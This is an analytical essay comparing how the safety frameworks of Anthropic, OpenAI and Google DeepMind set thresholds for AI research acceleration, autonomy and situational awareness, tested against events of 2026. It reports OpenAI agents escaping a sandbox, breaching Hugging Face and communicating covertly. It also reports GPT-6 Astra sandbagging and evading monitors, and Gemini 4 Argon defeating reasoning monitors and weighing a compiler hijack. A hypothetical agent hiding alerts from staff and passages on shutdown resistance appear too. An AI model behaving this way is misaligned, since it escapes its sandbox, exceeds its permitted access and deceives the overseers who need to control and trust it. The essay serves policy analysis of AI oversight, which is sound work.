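METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess for the underlying speed-up was about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving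 nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them around 12 times as productive, on average. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the true figure may be much lower. But even if they overestimated it by a lot, the productivity gain would still be far larger than a rough doubling in the rate of progress. In April, Anthropic clarified this distinction between productivity and the rate of progress.

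METR also found that much of the acceleration came from people using the models as research assistants. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on their own, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. This kind of speed-up can satisfy Anthropic's acceleration test, but it is weak evidence of advanced capability as Carlsmith defines it, because the models are still mainly helping experts work faster.

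Whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold was a close call. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

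Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from METR's findings for October that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. METR's confidence interval includes values above and below two, so the measurements alone can't prove her right. However, the policy's wording makes her conclusion easier to defend, because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling for which it is plausible that automation is substantially responsible.

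Anthropic came to the same conclusion within days, in documents for its stock-market flotation. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that the model does not meet the threshold, though Anthropic calls this assessment uncertain. The card also says that the model does not seem close to replacing the research staff.

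Both statements can be true because the card covers one model and the filing covers a trend. It makes sense to let expectations count because benchmark scores appear only after researchers have finished the work that produced them, so a company that waited for the scores to prove a doubling would recognise it late. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

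With METR involved, the public no longer has to rely on Anthropic's word alone, but it still has to rely heavily on METR's. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

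It is unclear what the November determination obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model, and the commitments to delay also refer to such models. Anthropic has determined that its overall progress meets the threshold but says its newest released model does not, so it is debatable whether these rules apply yet. The company told investors it was still evaluating the implications. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, but did not specify which part.

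## OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement and autonomy

OpenAI's threshold for the acceleration of AI research is much higher than Anthropic's, but crossing it has a heavier consequence. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model that can fully automate AI research until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The framework has no such threshold for a model's ability to act alone for long periods, or to copy itself and resist shutdown, although these abilities are closer to what worries Carlsmith.

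### The 2025 framework and its promised replacement

The framework has three "tracked categories" of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in a category if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical level if it creates a kind of route that has no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during the development of a Critical model whether or not it plans a release.

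An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a level and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

A month later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's announcement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promised only to "evolve" it but acknowledged that upcoming models called for a broader approach. When OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It does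 not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November, so the April 2025 thresholds still stand. The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, and one of them has since reached that level.

The framework is a voluntary commitment. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting its legal duties in California and the European Union, and the two partly overlap.

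### How OpenAI split up "model autonomy"

The framework's first version had a tracked category called Model Autonomy. The second version divides it into three. AI self-improvement remains a tracked category, with High and Critical levels. The other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation, became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting levels.

Long-range autonomy means carrying out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause one of the harms at the High level, such as a cyberattack. This includes manipulating people when necessary. Autonomous replication and adaptation means surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources to keep operating and grow, while committing crimes that together cause severe harm. This counts whether someone told the model to do it or the model acted on its own initiative.

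OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and severe consequences. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thinks self-improvement qualifies because AI capabilities could start to advance faster than people could follow, with consequences that are hard to predict or reverse. Self-improvement also needs different tests from autonomy. OpenAI judged its threat models for the other two categories too immature for tracking, but said those categories might qualify later.

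This makes some sense, since a company can't easily tie safeguards to a level it can't detect. But the criteria also keep a danger off the main list because it is hard to measure, and planning and strategic awareness are inherently hard to measure.

### What High and Critical self-improvement require

A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The first models OpenAI assessed under the new version, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach this threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 changes, argues that the threshold is low enough because models below it are not frightening in this respect.

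Critical means that a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough:

- **Leading indicator.** The model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- **Lagging indicator.** The model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024. It must do this "sustainably for several months".

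OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. The table below compares the 2024 pace with the doubling that Anthropic's acceleration test requires and with OpenAI's fivefold increase. It uses six months (26 weeks) for "several months".

| | 2024 pace | Doubled | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks per generation | 20 | 10 | 4 |
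| Generations in 26 weeks | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Progress in 26 weeks, in months at the 2024 pace | 6 | 12 | 30 |

The comparison is approximate because OpenAI's baseline is progress in 2024, while Anthropic's is progress without significant help from AI. OpenAI's lagging indicator also requires months of results, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires only an expected doubling.

A fivefold acceleration leaves people much less to do than a doubling. If people still did a fifth of the original work at the old speed, a new model generation would take at least four weeks, even if machines did the rest instantly. With a doubling, they could still do half of the original work. OpenAI's lagging indicator therefore requires something much closer to an automated laboratory than a doubling would, unless AI also made people several times as fast at the work they kept.

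### Objections to the fivefold test

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, argues that the Critical level would come too late because a superhuman research scientist could already do what the threshold is supposed to warn about. According to the critique, the lagging indicator allows roughly three years of progress to accumulate before OpenAI has to stop. The exact figure is two and a half years if the indicator's time period is read as six months, and 15 months if it is read as three.

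These figures are based on research jumping to five times its old pace overnight. If the pace instead rose steadily from one to five times the 2024 rate over a year, that year would bring three years' worth of progress. Six more months at the fivefold rate would bring the total to five and a half years' worth in 18 months. The figures also leave out any acceleration beyond fivefold, although in the critique's forecast it continues to tenfold and beyond.

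METR's best guess for Anthropic in October 2026 was a roughly twofold speed-up. A company at that level would have to speed up by another factor of two and a half before OpenAI's lagging indicator applied. Until then, the only safeguard OpenAI lists specifically for High self-improvement is tighter security.

OpenAI's test is hard to apply, which weakens the argument for a high bar, namely that crossing it means halting development and a false alarm would be very expensive. OpenAI doesn't define a generation, explain how to tell whether two releases represent equal progress, or say how many months count as several. According to the critique, even Epoch's estimate of how fast pre-training algorithms improve, one of the best-measured trends, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training, which researchers measure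 less precisely. OpenAI could spend months arguing over whether the pace had reached fivefold while the models kept improving.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. According to the critique, the system card for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), but none for self-improvement. The critique also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase. Outsiders can easily check the first condition, but the last depends on OpenAI's own assessment.

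The critique proposes a simpler rule, under which OpenAI would stop development once an independent body measured a model's time horizon at more than two months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that NeurIPS accepts. The number is arbitrary, and testing it would require two-month tasks and people to attempt them, but the rule would commit OpenAI in advance to a quantity that others could measure.

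OpenAI does not appear to have answered this critique directly, though some of its later actions are relevant to it. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed that the whole industry adopt capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing evenly among ten possibilities, so lower is better. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for shared measures of AI progress.

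OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time. A generation, which still lacks a definition, could eventually be defined as a fall in perplexity of a certain size. But perplexity may be a poor measure of gains from the later stages of training, and it doesn't measure whether a model plans or what it understands about power.

OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. This improves substantially on self-assessment, but none of these assignments includes judging how far AI has accelerated OpenAI's research.

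### Where the APS properties sit

Most of what drives Carlsmith's argument falls in the research categories, which have no levels of their own.

| Category | Status | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, High | Tracked | Not required; a good assistant is enough | Not required | Not required |
| Self-improvement, Critical | Tracked | Very probable | Likely, and nearly explicit in "research-scientist agent" | Not required |
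| Cybersecurity, Critical | Tracked | Very probable | Required by one of two alternative conditions | Not required |
| Long-range autonomy | Research | Enough to cause a High-level harm | Required in practice | Partly, if the plan involves manipulating people |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | Not necessarily above the best humans | Required in practice | Close to required |

Autonomous replication and adaptation is the category closest to the behaviour Carlsmith fears. A model that acquires resources, resists shutdown and expands its operations is gaining and keeping power, and to do so for long it would almost certainly need some idea of how people would respond. Two further research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, both depend on situational awareness. They cover a model's ability and tendency to mislead its testers or sabotage the controls on it.

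The tracked categories do cover some agentic abilities. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new strategy of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. The second route is agentic planning. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 and now deals with it through its usage policies. Persuasion is one of Carlsmith's examples of a skill that confers power, so a planner that excelled at it and understood politics could be an APS system without reaching any tracked level.

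The research categories still have some practical effect. If a model has long-range autonomy and is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI suggests requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment. The report would have to explain, for example, why the model would not cause the relevant harm on its own or how monitoring would stop it. But OpenAI has no level of autonomy or replication that would oblige it to halt development.

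### The Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, AI agents broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the agents ran on two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had been exchanging messages without permission.

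METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation scored them. Early accounts had suggested that they wanted to steal the test answers.

The incident is strong evidence of agentic planning, because the agents worked towards an objective for days, tried different approaches and coordinated their actions. Carlsmith allows a single planner to have many parts, so it doesn't matter much whether any one agent had the whole plan. The evidence of advanced capability is considerable but incomplete. Exploiting a previously unknown flaw to breach another company is expert work, but a successful attack does not establish that the agents were better at it than the best human experts.

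The incident is much weaker evidence of strategic awareness. The agents evidently understood a good deal about their test, which is situational awareness, and they recognised that access to other computers would help them. That resembles Carlsmith's imaginary grid controller, which hacks into extra computers to improve its routing. The case is also more realistic than that of the hide-and-seek agents, because these agents acted on the open internet and against their developers' restrictions. But an agent can want to understand a scoring system without any picture of what it could do with lasting control over a company, and without any reason to keep its access once the test is over. The incident therefore better supports the claim that planners will seize useful resources than the claim that they understand power in Carlsmith's sense.

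The framework has a tracked category for only part of this. The public argument about its red lines concerned cybersecurity, where they might apply. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but noted that it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and that it was unclear whether those in the attack qualified. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

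OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level but promised a technical report. In August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. The critics had a stronger case about the unreleased model, but even there the threshold's wording is consistent with both views.

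Autonomy came into the dispute only indirectly. In February, critics had claimed that OpenAI skipped required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated. That phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of safeguards includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use without repeating the condition. OpenAI's reading is possible but not the most natural. It also became much less useful as a defence after July, because agents that had operated independently for days plainly had some long-range autonomy.

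The incident does not seem to be isolated. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. It is unclear from the number alone how many involved planning.

### Astra's Critical designation

GPT-6 Astra took no part in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in the model. On 1 September it confirmed that level in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had done so for any of its models. It released Astra two days later.

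For Critical cyber ability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns.

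The restrictions on Astra mostly shifted computing power to other models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the reduction, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Halting work on one model may therefore do little to slow research in general, even though the self-improvement category is meant to guard against a rapid acceleration of research.

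The Critical designation covers only hacking, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also contains evidence relevant to the research categories. Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It could underperform in evaluations undetected when testers instructed it to, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. These results show more about what Astra can do on instruction than what it would choose to do, but they make its written reasoning less reliable evidence of its plans.

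### The automated research intern

The safety overview at the start of Astra's system card gives no level for self-improvement. OpenAI provided more evidence on 6 September, when it claimed that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

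By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments each, though they had more computing power. These usage figures don't measure how much faster research is going, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them.

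The agents still depend heavily on people. Over the previous six months, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people set priorities and judged which results to pursue. This agrees with the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents were good at engineering but poor at deciding what to do.

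On this evidence, OpenAI is well below the Critical threshold. Even its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would not necessarily be superhuman. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

It is much harder to judge whether the High threshold has been met. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, and the frequent interventions also suggest that the two aren't equivalent. But High depends on the effect across all of OpenAI's researchers compared with 2024, and three agent-days for every human day could plausibly have as much effect as giving each researcher one good assistant. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to estimate how much its researchers achieve now compared with 2024, which the usage figures don't measure.

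## Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research and situational awareness

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind has a threshold that names situational awareness. It is in version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), along with two thresholds for AI research. Google DeepMind published this version on 17 April, still listed it as the latest in July, and assessed a new model against its levels in October.

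### Tracked and critical capability levels

The framework has two tiers of threshold. At a critical capability level, a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. At a tracked capability level, which version 3.1 introduced, the harm would be significant but not severe. Google doesn't quantify either degree of harm, whereas OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars. The critical levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats. The tracked levels cover CBRN threats and situational awareness.

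Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it tests how close the model is to each level. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, so that a model does not cross a critical level unnoticed between rounds of testing. The table shows what follows when a model reaches one of the levels for misalignment or AI research. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

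| Consequence | Tracked level (situational awareness) | Critical levels (AI research) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards | Yes, periodically | Yes |
| Safety case, an argument that reviewers can check | No | Yes |
| Review before release outside Google | Yes | Yes |
| Review before high-risk use inside Google | Yes | Yes |
| Security for the weights | Whatever Google judges adequate | Level 3 or 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, or whatever Google judges adequate |
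| Deployment safeguards needed for further development | No | No |

High-risk use inside the company includes automating AI research and building Google's own security systems. These consequences are lighter than those at OpenAI, which halts development when a model reaches a Critical level. Google can keep developing a model at any level in the table, as long as it considers the weights secure enough.

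Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if other companies protect similar models no better. It argues that strict security at one company does society little good when equally capable models elsewhere are easy to steal. This argument is reasonable for theft, but it is a poor reason to relax protection against a misaligned model that might copy its own weights out of Google's computers, since weak security at other companies would not make that model any safer. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

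### What the situational awareness level requires

The tracked level's full name is Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when its instrumental reasoning makes it stealthy and situationally aware enough that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would help to achieve a goal. It is the part of the definition closest to agentic planning, but a model could have this ability without being a planner in Carlsmith's sense.

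Google defines situational awareness as a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting. A model might detect from file names that it is being tested, or find that nobody reads its logs at weekends, and act accordingly.

Stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight, such as a program that searches an agent's commands for forbidden words. Researchers who tested Gemini 2.5 and other models with five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness set a much higher standard. They argued that a model would need the stealth of a person at the 95th percentile to cause severe harm by scheming against its developers. They found that the models lacked both that level of stealth and basic situational awareness. A model could reach Google's tracked level well before it met the researchers' standard.

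The words "cannot rule out" mean that whether a model reaches the level depends on Google's evidence as well as on the model. If two companies had identical models, but only one had tests good enough to show that its copy could not escape oversight, the other company's copy would be at the level. A model could even reach the level mainly by learning to recognise tests, because Google could then no longer rely on the model's good test results.

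This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense when a model might hide what it can do. It also means outsiders learn fairly little when Google announces that a model has reached the level, because the model may be skilled at deception or the tests may have become uninformative.

### Awareness of a setting and awareness of power

Situational awareness is a system's understanding of its own circumstances, whereas strategic awareness is its understanding of the consequences of holding power. The difference matters because a system can escape control without wanting or understanding power.

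An agent could meet Google's level and still lack strategic awareness. Suppose an agent maintains the alarm software for a company's other AI systems, and its developers reward it for reducing false alarms. It discovers that staff read each day's alerts but not the weekly summaries, so it moves most of the alerts into the summaries and words its reports so that nobody asks why. The staff gradually lose track of what their other systems are doing. The agent has used accurate knowledge of its setting to get around its overseers, and has significantly weakened human control. But it may have no idea what it could do with control of the company, and its plans never involve gaining that control.

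The reverse case could be a planning system that a mining company has told to secure its supply of a rare metal. The system models which officials can grant permits, which rivals depend on a certain port, and how control of the port would let the company dictate terms for decades. It then plans to gain that control. Its model also covers, in general terms, what an AI system could do with more computing power. But its developers removed nearly all material about AI testing and monitoring from its training data, so it cannot work out who checks its plans or whether its figures come from a simulation. It also writes down every step for its reviewers. This system has strategic awareness but falls short of Google's level on both situational awareness and stealth.

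The mining system would be much harder to build than the alarm agent. A system that passes Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness can predict what would happen if it resisted shutdown, so it understands something about its own position. Training on internet text would usually teach it the rest. We should therefore expect most APS systems to reach Google's level, unless their overseers have unusually good evidence that the systems cannot escape control. A model that reaches Google's level is much less likely to be an APS system, because it can do so without being strategically aware or outperforming the best humans at anything.

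### Acceleration and automation of AI research

A model reaches the first AI research level, acceleration, when people have used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. Like Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI, this level depends on the model's effects. A newly trained model therefore cannot have reached it, however capable it is. If two companies trained the same model and only one used it for research, only that company's copy could reach the level.

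Google promises a safety case before any high-risk internal deployment of a model at this level, such as using it to automate AI research. But a model can reach the level only after people have used it in research and the results have appeared. Alert thresholds help, since Google can start preparing when a model seems close. Besides testing the model, Google can use information about its own research progress. It reasons that no outside group is likely to try harder than Google does to speed up AI research with Google's models, so its own experience is a good guide to what they make possible. That seems right, but Google gains this experience only after the model has been used in research.

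Google does not say how much faster "substantially" is. Anthropic specifies a doubling and OpenAI a fivefold increase, so Google keeps more discretion than either in deciding when it has crossed its threshold. An outsider would find it hard to show that Google had misapplied the threshold.

The automation level is a test of ability. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The natural reading of "any team" is that the model must be able to replace each of these teams. The threshold would be far lower if replacing one small team were enough, so it would help if Google explicitly ruled out that reading. The cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, which allows up to five times the cost. If a team costs $10 million a year, a model that did its work for $40 million could pass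 Anthropic's condition but not Google's.

Google recommends RAND's security level 4 for the weights of a model that can automate AI research, and level 3 for one that can accelerate it. It expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' working methods, so someone who stole only the weights would gain less.

| Level | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
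|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth and Situational Awareness | Not required | Nearly required, as instrumental reasoning | Not required |
| AI research, acceleration | Not required; tools that assist people could be enough | Not required | Not required |
| AI research, automation | Very probable | Likely in practice | Not required |

### From autonomy to a combined domain

Google introduced its framework in May 2024 with a post by Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The first version had separate domains for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. AGORA's entry for the February 2025 update, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, lists "deceptive alignment", in which a model deliberately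 undermines human control while appearing to cooperate, as one of two main concerns.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) set out two levels of instrumental reasoning. Level 1 was worded almost exactly like the present tracked level, and Google suggested an automated monitor of the model's written reasoning as a safeguard. A model at Level 2 could undermine control undetected even when people were monitoring that reasoning, and Google was still researching what to do about such a model. It called both levels illustrative and set no conditions for accepting the risk at either.

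Version 3.1 gave Level 1 practical effect but moved it down a tier. In 2025 it was, at least in name, a critical level, which is associated with severe harm. It is now a tracked level, which covers harm that is significant but not severe. Level 2 no longer exists and the tracked level has no upper limit, so a model that could evade all of Google's monitors would stay in the lower tier for misalignment unless it also met one of the AI research levels.

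Google merged misalignment and AI research into one domain and describes the result as a tiered approach. Misalignment risks may begin at the tracked level and may become severe at the AI research levels. Google expects some danger from agents before AI research is automated, but it assumes that misalignment becomes a severe risk at about the time when AI can speed up or take over AI research.

Google has given several reasons for linking the two. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) cites the potential for "undirected action" in models that can do advanced AI research, and the likelihood that developers will use such models to make and deploy AI. A misaligned model could then interfere with its successors. The 2025 framework adds that skill at AI research may indicate a greater ability to undermine human control, and that this skill gives companies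 an incentive to use models more widely.

These are good reasons to worry about a misaligned AI researcher, but they don't show that other misaligned agents are less dangerous. The specialist in hacking and persuasion from the comparison with AGI is a clear counterexample, since it could be an APS system and still be very bad at machine learning. It would probably reach Google's critical levels for cyberattacks and manipulation, but Google treats those as risks of misuse by people and requires the deployment safeguards for them only when it releases a model outside the company. If Google used the specialist to build its own security systems, only the tracked misalignment level would apply, and that level requires a risk assessment but no safety case.

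The merger can also cause the opposite mistake. A collection of research tools that never plan could reach the acceleration level, and Google would then need a safety case that accounted for misalignment, even though the tools had no objectives that could be misaligned. That would create some unnecessary work, but underestimating the specialist could do much more harm. Separate critical levels for misalignment would avoid that underestimate.

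### The assessment of Gemini 4

In October 2026 Google assessed its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. According to the company's summary, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the Stealth and Situational Awareness level and the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological threats. Google had also built a platform to monitor its agents and respond to their actions.

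The situational awareness level is a point at which Google cannot rule out a loss of control, and Google cannot rule out that Argon is near that point. If Google cannot tell whether Argon already has the necessary abilities, it is hard to see how it could rule out a loss of control, which would mean Argon has reached the level. Google avoids that conclusion by saying Argon is "approaching" the level, but its precautions are much like those the level calls for.

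Some of the evidence for caution concerns the tests themselves. According to Zvi, Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results. Its written reasoning is readable by default, but Argon can often defeat monitors of that reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. This ability is uncomfortably close to the Level 2 that Google dropped. Google considers such monitoring one of its most effective techniques and tries to preserve it by not training models directly against the monitors.

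One passage of Argon's reasoning shows how situational awareness can extend into strategic awareness, which includes predicting how people will respond. The model considered hijacking a compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, but decided not to because it thought it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. It evidently considered who might be watching and how they would react, and that prediction influenced its decision. But Argon was predicting its own exposure, and nothing in the passage concerns what it could do with power. This is also a single passage, and a model that suspects it is being tested may reason differently elsewhere.

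Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more reassuring about AI research. It finds that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved, but it finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. If both findings are correct, Argon meets neither AI research level. As at Anthropic, automating parts of the research does not necessarily speed up the whole very much.

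That same month, METR measured a rough doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. Google may have gained less from its models, or the two assessments may have measured different things. METR's investigation was independent, whereas Google relied on a "holistic" assessment of its own research. Zvi thinks holistic assessments work well in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one without it. He considers the leading developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but says none of them will commit to anything.

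Two weeks after making Argon widely available, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that Carbon had run for days inside the company, persisting through dead ends on complex engineering tasks, and that researchers and models were working together "to advance capabilities faster". His remarks are promotional, but they describe longer planning and a larger role in research, which the framework's levels for misalignment and AI research are meant to detect.

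Google says Carbon has the same layers of safeguards as Argon, but that does not show which levels Carbon reaches. A select group of cybersecurity experts were the first to use Carbon. The framework lets Google release a model to a small number of trusted testers before completing a full assessment, if its internal reviewers judge the remaining risk acceptable.

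## Where the thresholds coincide and diverge, tested on the systems of 2026

The table below answers the six comparison questions for each threshold. AGI has a single row, although its definitions differ widely.

| Threshold | Ability, use or effect? | How broad and how high? | Planning? | Strategic awareness? | One system or many? | Testable before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | Ability, and how the system chooses actions | Narrow and high: beats the best humans at something that confers power | Required | Required | Either, if the parts plan together | In principle; planning and awareness are hard to test |
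| AGI | Ability | Broad; the level runs from an educated adult to better than any worker | Implied by the most demanding definitions | Implied by the most demanding definitions, less clearly | Usually one | Yes, once people agree on a definition |
| Transformative AI | Effect; ability in some versions | Society-wide | Not required | Not required | Either | Only the versions about ability |
| PASTA | Ability | Essentially all research | Not required, but likely | Not required | Either | Yes, field by field |
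| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Ability, reliance and access | Narrow and moderate | Required, as goal-directed operation | Not required | Either | Yes |
| Anthropic, automated research | Ability to replace staff, or a doubled pace | AI research; high | Not required | Not required | Either | Replacement yes; the doubling partly by forecast |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Effect on researchers' work | AI research; a good assistant | Not required | Not required | One model | Yes, by substitute tests |
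| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Ability, or a fivefold pace | AI research; very high | Likely | Not required | One model | Only the ability |
| OpenAI, autonomy and replication (no levels) | Ability | Narrow; enough to cause severe harm | Required in practice | Partly, or nearly, required | One model | Not yet reliably |
| Google, Stealth and Situational Awareness | Ability, and the developer's evidence | Narrow and moderate | Nearly required | Not required | One model | Yes, unless the model recognises tests |
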